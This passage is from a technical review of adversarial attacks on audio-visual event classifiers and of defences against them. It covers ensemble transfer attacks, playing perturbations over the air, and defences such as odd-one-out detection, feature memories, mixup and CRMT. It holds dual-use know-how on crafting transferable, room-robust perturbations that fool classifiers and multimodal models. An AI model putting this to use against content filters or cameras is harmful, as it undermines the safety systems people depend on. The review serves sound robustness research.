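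On MIT-MUSIC, the combined attack reached 97.1%, compared with 85.1% for the best earlier method. Perturbations transferred more easily between classifiers with similar designs, for example from one that concatenated its features to one that used the same encoders but added the features.

Zhang and colleagues also used seven of the eight Kinetics-Sounds classifiers as surrogates to attack the eighth, and repeated this with each classifier as the target. Plain FGSM averaged 79.9% against the classifiers that concatenated their features. Attacks with the new losses, separately or together, reached 100% against every target.

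This shows what an attacker can do with very good information about the target. The surrogates always include a classifier that has the same two encoder types as the target and differs only in the fusion step, and all eight classifiers learned the same classes from the same dataset. A platform's private filter might have a different architecture, other classes and far more training data. The size of the perturbations also matters, and the main text doesn't give the budgets.

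The ensemble attacks did better than the white-box attacks. At equal budgets, this can happen only if the white-box attacks failed to find stronger perturbations, because an attacker with the target's weights could always use the ensemble's perturbation. The white-box rate of 78.3% is therefore a poor guide to the most damage an attack could do.

A small test on VideoLLaMA2 provides better evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar model. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations for 100 clips on the ordinary classifiers, then prompted VideoLLaMA2 to name the main object making the sound. It answered wrongly on 74 clips with their combined attack and on 41 with PAM. In one clip, it mistook an aeroplane for car racing. Without an error rate for the clean clips, we can't tell how many of the 74 errors the perturbations caused, but the 33-clip difference shows that the choice of attack mattered.

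### Does an attack on the sound alone transfer?

The main attacks of Zhang and colleagues alter both streams, so their results don't measure audio-only transfer. The masking results suggest that much of the effect may come through the picture. Researchers could test this by repeating the eight-classifier experiment twice, altering only the sound and then only the picture. The modality-misalignment loss would still work in both cases, because moving one stream's features away from the other's clean features also makes the streams less similar.

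Hussain and colleagues found that audio-only attacks transferred weakly between models that take sound, video and text. Their perturbation flipped 10.3% of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers, but only 4.6% of Qwen 2.5 Omni's and 3.6% of Qwen 3 Omni's. The objective they used was already weak against VideoLLaMA2, so a stronger attack might transfer better.

Experiments with sound-only networks suggest that transfer depends partly on the form in which the networks receive the sound. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) compared transfer between networks trained on three kinds of input. Attacks transferred least between networks that used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, better with ordinary spectrograms, and best on average with spectrograms from a wavelet transform, which measures low and high frequencies over different lengths of time. An attacker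 who guesses the target's architecture correctly may therefore still fail if the target's input format discards the details that the perturbation changes.

The other reason is the trained weights. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports attacks that use inaudible perturbations on networks that remove background noise from speech. These attacks failed to transfer between three published versions of one network, Demucs, let alone to a different architecture. A perturbation computed on two versions and tested on the third made the speech sound worse but left it intelligible. The audio-visual ensemble attack had a 100% success rate, but it only had to change a classifier's top class, whereas an attack on a denoiser has to ruin a whole stretch of speech.

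### From a loudspeaker to a microphone

An attacker near a home camera can't edit its audio file and would have to play the perturbation aloud. In the simplest case, the attacker plays a prepared clip x_a with its perturbation δ_a, and the microphone records

recording = r ∗ (x_a + δ_a) + n

The room impulse response r describes the direct sound and its echoes as delayed copies, each with its own strength. The star stands for convolution, which adds these copies together. The term n is background noise, including noise from the equipment. Loudspeakers and microphones also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), an early study of speech recognition, attributes the difficulty of such attacks to echoes and to noise from the loudspeaker and microphone.

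Even one echo can change a perturbation. Suppose part of the perturbation is a faint 1,000 Hz tone, and sound reflected from a table travels 17 centimetres further than the direct sound. The reflection arrives about half a millisecond late, which is half a cycle of the tone. If it is 80% as strong as the direct sound, it cancels 80% of the tone. At 2,000 Hz, the same delay is a full cycle, so the reflection makes the tone 80% stronger. The echo changes the dog's bark in the same way, but a classifier trained on many recordings will usually still recognise a bark. The perturbation, however, depends on a particular pattern of frequencies and timing, which the echo alters.

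According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), a timing error of less than a millisecond can also disable a perturbation with an L-infinity norm below 0.002.

Torp and colleagues played their altered sounds through a small studio loudspeaker and recorded them with a professional microphone and an iPhone 16 Pro, 18 inches (46 centimetres) in front of it. They recorded outdoors in a noisy part of Hollywood on a Friday evening, and in a parked car with the engine off and the windows closed. The larger of the PGD perturbations remained strong after playback against the CLAP encoders for which they had been computed. A small perturbation can therefore still work after being played through the air, at least over this short distance.

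The results are much weaker for Audio Flamingo 2, whose encoder the attackers didn't have. In the iPhone recordings, the small perturbations made the model choose the attacker's class in 1.25% to 11.8% of cases. The replacement sounds did so in 18% to 19%. When Torp and colleagues supplied the files digitally, the rates were:

| Attack on Audio Flamingo 2, digital | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K |
|---|---|---|
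| Small perturbation | 3.3% | 13.1% |
| Replacement sound | 8.2% | 31.1% |

The replacement attack's 18% to 19% success rate after playback is more than twice its digital rate on ESC-50, so it presumably comes from UrbanSound8K. If so, playback reduced the attack's success rate by roughly 40%. The small perturbations barely transferred to this model even before playback, so their success rate could not fall much further. Random guessing would pick the attacker's class 2% of the time on ESC-50 and 10% on UrbanSound8K, so the small perturbations' results after playback are not clear evidence of any targeted effect.

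Neither location is much like a living room. The microphone is so close to the loudspeaker that the direct sound is much louder than most echoes, and few surfaces outdoors reflect sound. A camera on the far side of a room would pick up more reflected sound relative to the direct sound.

For indoor playback, the best evidence comes from speech recognition. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested a speech recogniser on 100 spoken sentences played to a phone indoors, once clean and once altered. The word error rate was 7.45% for the clean recordings and 78.23% for the altered ones, so the playback caused few of the errors. But the study tested only one indoor setting, with the phone facing the loudspeaker, and it altered the speech by changing its features and synthesising it again rather than by adding a small perturbation to the waveform.

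An attacker can prepare for an unknown room by computing one perturbation that works in many rooms. For a fused classifier with a clean picture, the objective would be

maximise the average over r of L(F(r ∗ (x_a + δ_a) + n, x_v), y)

*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) applies this idea to speech recognition with 615 impulse responses measured in real places. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) uses more than 700 simulated rooms and also models the frequency response of the loudspeaker and microphone. The attacker still needs gradients from the target model or a similar surrogate. The averaging also leaves fewer perturbations that work, so a successful one may have to be larger and easier to hear.

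*Adversarial Music* (2019) attacked Amazon Alexa's wake-word detector with limited knowledge of the model, using a perturbation disguised as a piece of music and played over the air. People can hear the music, but it sounds ordinary, so the perturbation doesn't need to be quiet to avoid suspicion.

The attacks on audio-visual event classifiers covered here were all digital, and Yang, Lin and colleagues list physical attacks as future work. Someone trying to fool a live camera can't know exactly what the microphone will record or when, so they would need a perturbation that works for many sounds and start times, similar to the universal perturbations that Li and colleagues computed on AudioSet. Loud ordinary noise might be simpler. It requires neither the model's weights nor a surrogate, and it lowered CAV-MAE's accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

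## Which defences help when only one stream is attacked?

Some defences against single-stream attacks try to find the attacked stream and discard it, which has worked well with three streams but is much harder with two. Others make each stream harder to attack. On Kinetics-Sounds, one such defence raised accuracy from 11.0% to 46.4% under an attack on the sound, but attacks on the sound still did far more damage than attacks on the picture.

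How well a defence performs in tests depends on what the attacker knew about it. If researchers add a filter to a classifier but compute their perturbations on the unfiltered version, they learn only whether those perturbations still fool the classifier after filtering. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and computes gradients through the whole defended system. Anyone with the target's weights can do this, so a defence tested only against non-adaptive attacks may be much weaker than it looks.

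### Finding the odd one out

Yang, Lin and colleagues added a detector and a new fusion layer to their EPIC-Kitchens classifier. The detector, which they call the odd-one-out network, compares the feature vectors of the picture, the motion and the sound to estimate which stream an attacker has altered. It outputs four probabilities, one for each stream being the attacked one and one for all three being clean. The fusion layer can leave out any one stream.

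The fusion layer contains four small networks, or experts. Three of them each combine two streams and leave out the picture, the motion or the sound, while the fourth combines all three streams. The layer's output z is an average of the experts' outputs e, weighted by the detector's probabilities o:

z = o₁ · e₁ + o₂ · e₂ + o₃ · e₃ + o₄ · e₄

Suppose the picture and the motion each score "dog barking" 3 points above "siren", and the detector gives a probability of 0.8 that the sound is the attacked stream. If the experts' outputs were class scores, the expert without the sound would score the dog 6 points higher, which contributes 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points to the weighted average. The other three experts share the remaining weight of 0.2, so their average margin for the siren would have to exceed 24 points to change the label. In a plain sum of the three streams, a false margin of just over 6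 points from the sound would be enough. The protection therefore depends on the detector. If its probability for the sound fell to 0.3, the other experts would need an average margin of about 2.6 points for the siren to change the label.

For every training clip, the researchers attacked each of the three streams separately, so the model saw the clip once clean and three times with one stream perturbed. They trained the detector to identify the right stream and the whole model to predict the right action. They recomputed the attacks as the defended model changed, so the training included perturbations that exploited the detector's errors. They did not change the three encoders.

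The table gives action accuracy in per cent. The two alternatives in the middle use the same encoders, and their fusion layers were also trained on attacked clips. Gated fusion multiplies each stream's features by learned factors before combining them.

| Classifier | Clean | Picture attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, ordinary training | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
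| Concatenation, trained on attacked clips | 30.5 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Gated fusion, trained on attacked clips | 30.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| Odd-one-out network | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Separate model without the attacked stream | – | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |

(The supplement has 21.1 instead of 22.1 for the attack on motion.)

The last row shows the oracle models described earlier, which give an approximate upper bound. The odd-one-out model reaches 77% of this bound when the picture is attacked, 93% for motion and 86% for sound. Its detector identifies the attacked stream in 73.4%, 88.6% and 84.7% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. The model comes closest to the bound on motion attacks, which are also the ones it detects most reliably. When Yang, Lin and colleagues replaced the detector with a random one, action accuracy fell to 0.0% under all three attacks.

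The detector recognises only 66.8% of clean clips as clean and wrongly flags a stream as attacked in the rest. These false alarms do little harm, because leaving out a clean stream lowers accuracy by only a few points and the detector's weights rarely need to exclude a stream completely.

Detection is easier when the streams contain much of the same information. On the driving dataset KITTI, where each sensor is nearly enough on its own, the detector finds the attacked stream in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases. Average precision for cars is then between 85.1% and 89.8%, at most 5.4 points below the bound. In EPIC-Kitchens, the sound of chopping and the picture of an onion have less in common, so a perturbed stream is harder to tell from a clean one that contains different evidence.

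All the attacks in the table are adaptive. If the group had tested only transfer attacks, with perturbations computed on single-stream classifiers, gated fusion would have looked nearly as robust as the odd-one-out model. Under those attacks, it keeps an accuracy of 22.7% when the picture is attacked, 25.2% for motion and 26.3% for the sound. When the attacker uses the gradients of the gated model itself, those figures drop to 6.2%, 14.3% and 7.0%.

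The danger may be greater than even the adaptive attacks show. They use ten PGD steps to raise the classification loss. An attacker could run more steps, or add a term that lowers the detector's probability for the attacked stream and so restores that stream's influence. Yang, Lin and colleagues also perturbed the features directly, bypassing the encoders. The model kept an accuracy of 20.8% to 23.5%, but this attack was weaker than the input attack for all three streams.

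The defence trains fewer parameters than adversarial training of the whole network, because the encoders' weights don't change. On KITTI, the researchers had to train only 6.8 million of about 208 million parameters. The reduction is smaller on EPIC-Kitchens, where the fusion network has 57.9 million parameters and the encoders only 30.8 million. But every training step needs an attack on each stream, and the gradients for those attacks still have to pass through the encoders.

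The researchers also argue that their method preserves clean accuracy better than adversarial training of the whole network. On CMU-MOSI, the sentiment dataset, their model scores 82.0% on clean clips and the adversarially trained one 61.2%. But the adversarially trained model's accuracy rises to 74.4% when they attack the sound. This makes the comparison unreliable, because a properly optimised attack can't raise accuracy by 13 points when the attacker could always leave the clip unchanged. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* avoids such results by counting an example as robust only if the model classifies both the clean and the attacked version correctly.

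The detector also matters less on CMU-MOSI than on EPIC-Kitchens. When the sound is attacked, accuracy is 74.5% with a random detector and 73.2% with the trained one. Training the fusion layers on attacked clips evidently provides most of the protection on CMU-MOSI.

### When two streams disagree

An audio-visual event classifier usually has only two streams. If the picture indicates a dog and the sound indicates a siren, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one the attacker altered. If a clean motion stream also indicates a dog, the attacker more probably altered the sound. Yang, Lin and colleagues therefore restricted their study to three or more streams with one of them attacked. An attacker who could alter two of three streams could make them agree on the wrong label, and the detector might then discard the clean one.

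Their equations would also work for two streams, but the detector would need some other clue, such as feature values larger than clean sounds ever produce. An adaptive attacker can look for perturbations that lack such clues. Sound and picture also don't match in almost half of the ordinary clips in the VGGSound test set, so a detector that treated every mismatch as an attack would raise many false alarms.

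Yang, Lin and colleagues ran a small experiment with UCF101 that suggests how much a second clean input can help. They classified several frames from each clip separately, averaged the outputs, and attacked one of the frames.

| Frames | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with one frame attacked | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.4% | 46.9% | 25.5 |
| 3 | 73.0% | 62.0% | 11.0 |
| 4 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 7.3 |
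| 5 | 73.5% | 67.0% | 6.5 |

Adding a second clean frame cuts the damage by more than half, while further frames help less. But frames from the same clip are far more alike than a picture and a soundtrack. Averaging did not protect the three streams of EPIC-Kitchens.

A two-stream classifier could instead check each stream separately. Wen and colleagues describe a defence for speech recognition that processes a recording, has several recognisers transcribe it, and compares the transcripts. A perturbation fitted to one recogniser often won't have the same effect on the others, so a large difference between transcripts suggests an attack. An event classifier could similarly compress the sound slightly, or pass it to several sound classifiers, and check whether the label is still "siren". If it isn't, but the picture is still labelled "dog" after the same kind of test, there is reason to distrust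 the sound.

The survey also covers purification, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification. One method uses a ready-made diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise, and doesn't require retraining the classifier. It could clean the sound without anyone having to detect an attack first. But an adaptive attacker can average gradients over many processed versions of a sound, much as an attacker preparing for playback can average over many rooms. Tests of such a defence on event classifiers would have to include that attack.

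### Separate features and a memory of clean ones

Tian and Xu's defence adds the cosine similarity of the sound and picture features to the classification loss during training, which makes the two feature vectors less similar. It doesn't identify which stream is attacked. Because the features are never negative, the similarity can't fall below zero. It reaches zero when no position is nonzero in both vectors, as with sound features of (3, 0, 1, 0) and picture features of (0, 2, 0, 4).

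The dissimilarity loss is meant to make the clips of each class form a tight cluster far from other classes, so that an attacker has to move a clip further to change its label. Tian and Xu argue that when the sound and picture features have to differ, the classification loss will make each stream separate the classes in its own way. This link between dissimilarity and tight clusters is indirect, but their plots show tighter clusters, especially for the picture. In their tests on AVE under an FGSM attack on the sound, the dissimilarity loss raised accuracy from 40.55% to 57.21%, while training the two sets of features to be similar lowered it to 35.82%.

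The other part of the defence is a memory of feature vectors from clean training clips. At test time, the classifier approximates the features of a new clip by a weighted sum of stored ones. For the sound, it looks for weights α that minimise

‖f_a − M_a α‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values of α)

The columns of M_a are the stored vectors, and the penalty, with λ set to 0.1, favours solutions that use only a few of them. Suppose the memory contains just one vector, (1, 0), and an attacked sound has features (0.9, 0.6). The best weight is 0.85, so the reconstruction is (0.85, 0). Tian and Xu got better results from averaging the reconstruction with the original, which gives (0.875, 0.3) here. This halves the second feature, which the memory cannot reproduce. But if the perturbation turned the dog's sound features into those of a typical siren, a memory containing features of real sirens would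 reproduce them almost perfectly.

The table gives results for the two parts together under MIM, with an L-infinity budget of 0.06.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | undefended | 88.46% | 20.19% | 16.35% | 0.00% |
| MIT-MUSIC | defended | 90.38% | 64.42% | 27.88% | 18.27% |
| Kinetics-Sounds | undefended | 72.42% | 11.18% | 9.63% | 0.32% |
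| Kinetics-Sounds | defended | 71.33% | 44.72% | 16.04% | 9.99% |
| AVE | undefended | 70.40% | 15.17% | 10.20% | 0.25% |
| AVE | defended | 71.39% | 52.99% | 14.43% | 11.44% |

The defence hardly changes clean accuracy, and it helps much more against attacks on the sound than on the picture, mostly because of the dissimilarity loss. Under FGSM on AVE, the loss alone adds 16.7 points when the attack alters the sound but only 0.5 when it alters the picture. The memory alone adds 4.2 points for sound attacks and 3.2 for picture attacks, but it requires solving a small optimisation problem for each stream of every new clip.

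The method that solves this problem is differentiable, so an attacker could backpropagate through the memory. Tian and Xu don't say whether their attacks did this. If they didn't, the memory's real benefit may be smaller than reported. This doubt doesn't apply to the dissimilarity loss, because it only affects the trained weights, which any white-box attack on the trained model already uses.

Yang, Wei and colleagues retested the defence on their Kinetics-Sounds classifier, which relies on sound. The defence raised the classifier's score by 20.4 points under an attack on the sound but lowered it by 4.0 points under an attack on the picture.

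### The shortcut of ignoring the sound

A classifier that ignores the sound is immune to attacks on the sound. Defences that make a classifier rely less on the sound can therefore look successful when they have only moved the weakness to the picture. Tian and Xu found this pattern in PCL, an image defence that pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. On Kinetics-Sounds, attacking the sound with MIM lowers the PCL model's accuracy only from 64.50% to 62.98%, but even its clean accuracy is below the 66.08% of a classifier trained on pictures alone.

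To account for the shortcut, they proposed a relative-improvement score. It adds clean accuracy to the average accuracy under the three attacks (sound, picture and both), then subtracts the same sum for the undefended classifier:

RI = (clean + average attacked)_defended − (clean + average attacked)_undefended

For the undefended classifier on Kinetics-Sounds, the average under MIM is (11.18 + 9.63 + 0.32) / 3 = 7.04, so the sum is 72.42 + 7.04 = 79.46. For the full defence, the average is (44.72 + 16.04 + 9.99) / 3 = 23.58 and the sum is 71.33 + 23.58 = 94.91. The relative improvement is 94.91 − 79.46 = 15.45. The same calculation gives the scores of the other models:

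| Model | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked | RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.42 | 11.18 | 9.63 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Picture only | 66.08 | 66.08 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 12.49 |
| PCL | 64.50 | 62.98 | 20.26 | 19.97 | 19.44 |
| Full defence | 71.33 | 44.72 | 16.04 | 9.99 | 15.45 |

The score doesn't penalise a defence enough for discarding the sound. Discarding it entirely scores 12.49 points, because clean accuracy falls by only 6.34 points while accuracy under the attack on the sound rises by 54.90, which is much larger than the loss even when divided by three. PCL scores higher than the full defence, although Tian and Xu regard it as biased towards the picture. On MIT-MUSIC and AVE, the full defence has the highest score.

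A stricter measure would take the lower of the two single-stream accuracies. The picture-only model would then score 5.77, less than the undefended classifier's 9.63, so ignoring the sound would not improve the score. PCL would still lead on Kinetics-Sounds, with 20.26 against 16.04, because it also makes the picture harder to attack. The full defence would lead on MIT-MUSIC, with 27.88 against 17.31, and on AVE, with 14.43 against 7.21.

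The full defence still uses the sound. On Kinetics-Sounds, its clean accuracy is about five points higher than the picture-only model's. The retest by Yang, Wei and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because they also removed each stream in turn. Removing the sound lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy by 41.3 points and the defended one's by 38.8, so the defended classifier still relied on the sound almost as much.

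Ignoring the sound can also be sensible. If the attacker can alter only the sound, the picture-only model's accuracy on attacked clips is 66.08%, much better than the full defence's 44.72%. The full defence does better on clean clips, at 71.33%, so the choice depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction q of clips has attacked sound, the full defence's expected accuracy is (71.33 − 26.61q)%, which falls below 66.08% once q exceeds about 0.20. A platform that expects fewer than one in five clips to be attacked this way would therefore do better to keep the sound, at least if it wants the highest accuracy over all clips. For a filter for prohibited material, accuracy on the attacked clips may matter much more.

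### Mixing training clips

Mixup trains the network on blends of clips. With a mixing weight of 0.7, for example, a clip of a barking dog and a clip of a siren become one clip whose sound and frames are 70% dog and 30% siren, with a label split in the same proportions. This is meant to make the classifier's scores change gradually between classes.

In 2022, Li and colleagues restricted mixup to pairs in which both clips come from classes with a convexity below 0.5 and a density above 8, by their own measures. This is meant to smooth the boundaries of irregular classes by using clips from parts of feature space where the network has seen many examples. Training needs no attacks, so it takes much less computation than adversarial training. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per batch needs roughly eleven gradient calculations per batch instead of one.

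| Dataset | Training | Clean | Both streams attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet, mAP | ordinary | 0.427 | 0.182 |
| AudioSet, mAP | adversarial training | 0.397 | 0.199 |
| AudioSet, mAP | selective mixup | 0.424 | 0.234 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy | ordinary | 86.5% | 5.0% |
| Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy | selective mixup | 85.5% | 15.2% |

On AudioSet, selective mixup does better than adversarial training on both clean and attacked clips, though neither comes close to restoring clean performance. On Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy under attack triples but AUC falls from 0.824 to 0.623, so the classifier picks the right top class more often but ranks clips less reliably overall.

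Li and colleagues tested the defended models only with joint attacks. On Kinetics-Sounds, accuracy with the defence was 15.2% under the joint attack, so it is probably at least that high under a picture-only attack, compared with 6.6% without the defence. We can't infer much about attacks on the sound alone, which had almost no effect on the undefended classifier.

In the single-stream tests by Yang, Wei and colleagues, a version of mixup added only 3.7 points when the sound was attacked and 1.0 when the picture was attacked. They don't mention the convexity and density thresholds in their description, so they may have tested ordinary mixup. The defence adds no component at test time that an attacker could overlook, so in principle an ordinary white-box attack on the trained model is already adaptive.

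### Strengthening the neglected stream

CRMT, the training method of Yang, Wei and colleagues, tries to correct the imbalance between the streams directly. In an ordinary linear layer, the same weights determine both how a stream separates the classes and how much it counts. CRMT splits these roles. For each class k it learns a direction of length one in the sound features, u_k,a, and another in the picture features, u_k,v, plus a separate weight for each stream:

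s_k = a_k,a · (u_k,a · f_a) + a_k,v · (u_k,v · f_v) + b_k

Within each stream, the directions for different classes are at right angles to one another. Training then has two steps.

The first step trains the encoders, the directions and the weights with the usual cross-entropy loss and an extra penalty for small margins. For each stream, the penalty compares the wrong classes with the right one:

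R = (sum of e^score over the wrong classes) / e^(score of the right class)

The penalty for a clip is the logarithm of the sum of two R values, one for the sound and one for the picture. Suppose there are three classes, and the right one scores 2 from the sound and 0.5 from the picture, while both wrong ones score 0 in each stream. R is then 0.27 for the sound and 1.21 for the picture, and the penalty is 0.39. Raising the right class's picture score by one point lowers the penalty by 0.73, but raising its sound score by one point lowers it by only 0.12. Training therefore acts mainly on the picture, which is the neglected stream. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the combined score, so it does not distinguish between the streams in this way.

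The second step keeps the encoders and directions fixed and changes only the stream weights, to raise the average lower bound on the size of a perturbation that can flip the label. Suppose the right class leads by 0.5 in the sound and 0.2 in the picture, and one unit of perturbation can reduce those leads by 6 and 0.5, respectively. With both weights at 1, the bound is 0.7 / √(6² + 0.5²) = 0.12. Reducing the sound's weight to 0.1 raises the bound to 0.25 / √(0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.32.

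Taken too far, this step would amount to ignoring the sound. This didn't happen on Kinetics-Sounds, where the CRMT classifier depends about equally on both streams.

In tests on UCF101, the orthogonal directions alone didn't improve robustness, but each of the two steps did, and the combination worked best. Yang, Wei and colleagues found that repeating both steps helped somewhat, but they judged one round to be enough, which limits the computation needed.

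The next table compares CRMT with adversarial training on Kinetics-Sounds under PGD attacks with an L2 budget of 1.0. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two attacks, and the last column divides accuracy under the sound attack by clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Gap in points | Share kept under sound attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 11.0% | 61.6% | 50.6 | 17% |
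| Adversarial training | 65.6% | 36.9% | 63.2% | 26.3 | 56% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 32.7% | 68.2% | 35.5 | 43% |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2% | 46.4% | 69.8% | 23.4 | 61% |

Combining adversarial training with CRMT roughly halves the gap between the two attacks. Adversarial training alone accounts for 25.9 of the 35.4 points gained under the attack on the sound, and CRMT adds the other 9.5. Much of CRMT's contribution comes from making the classifier more accurate in general, since it also raises clean accuracy by 10.6 points, while the share of clean accuracy kept under the attack rises only from 56% to 61%.

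CRMT adds no filter or detector, so a white-box attack on the trained model already accounts for the defence. The attack may still have missed stronger perturbations. When the sound is attacked, PGD reduces the combined defence's accuracy to 46.4%, only 2.4 points lower than a single gradient step does.

CRMT helps much less when the streams interact before the last layer, a case the basic version of the theory doesn't cover. Yang, Wei and colleagues applied it to a network whose two encoders exchange information partway through, and accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds under a joint PGD attack rose from 32.1% to 33.6%. In the network that only concatenates the features, accuracy under the same attack rose from 26.8% to 46.8%.

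The results also suggest that a detector could complement this kind of training by removing attacked sound. At these budgets, the classifier trained with CRMT and attacked clips scores 46.4% when the sound is attacked and 62.6% when it is missing, so a reliable detector would recover another 16 points. A good defence would keep an attacked picture, because removing it would reduce accuracy from 69.8% to 54.7%.

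### Cheaper and more varied adversarial training

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for video because every training clip needs perturbations for many frames and moments of sound. Zhang, Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by sharing perturbations over time. They divide a clip into segments, sample some of the frames and sound in each, compute a perturbation that works for the samples, and apply it to the whole segment. For a clip with 30 frames in three segments, a sampling ratio of 20% would mean computing gradients for 6 frames instead of 30. In their tests, larger samples took longer and made the model more robust, but the gains in robustness eventually became small.

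The training also varies in difficulty in cycles, an approach known as curriculum training. Early in each cycle, the attacks use few steps and only a small part of each clip, and the fusion layer drops few of its neurons. All three then increase. This is meant to stop the model from learning to resist only one kind of attack at one strength.

In one Kinetics-Sounds classifier, keeping both the sampling and the dropout at 20% improved the defence's success rate by 3.8 points over plain adversarial training. Raising both gradually from 5% to 20% added another 0.8 points with a linear schedule or 1.4 with a cosine-shaped one. Some settings, such as a constant 5% for both, made the attacks used in training too weak and reduced robustness.

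Zhang, Liang and colleagues then tested several defences against their strongest attack, computed on the defended models themselves. Across eight classifiers, defences based on adversarial training beat the others by 10.9 points. Their own defence beat CRMT with adversarial training by 2.28 points on average, and by 2.2 on MIT-MUSIC. That small lead may come partly from the test, because they evaluated their defence with the same kind of attack it trains on. The attacks altered both streams, so these results don't show whether curriculum training narrows the gap between sound and picture.

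*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) measures each kind of input separately, but without fusion. It tests three models, ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind, that map images, video, sound and other inputs into a shared feature space. Before any defence, LanguageBind labels 94.7% of clean sounds correctly, but its accuracy on video collapses under attack. UniBind still labels 13.7% of attacked videos correctly at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The defence trains against a single strong attack at that same budget, on the assumption that the robustness carries over to smaller budgets.

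These models classify one kind of input at a time, so their results describe the encoders but not the fusion step. To test whether a hardened sound encoder protects the fused prediction, researchers would have to connect it to a picture encoder, train the fusion layer, and attack the sound again through the complete model.
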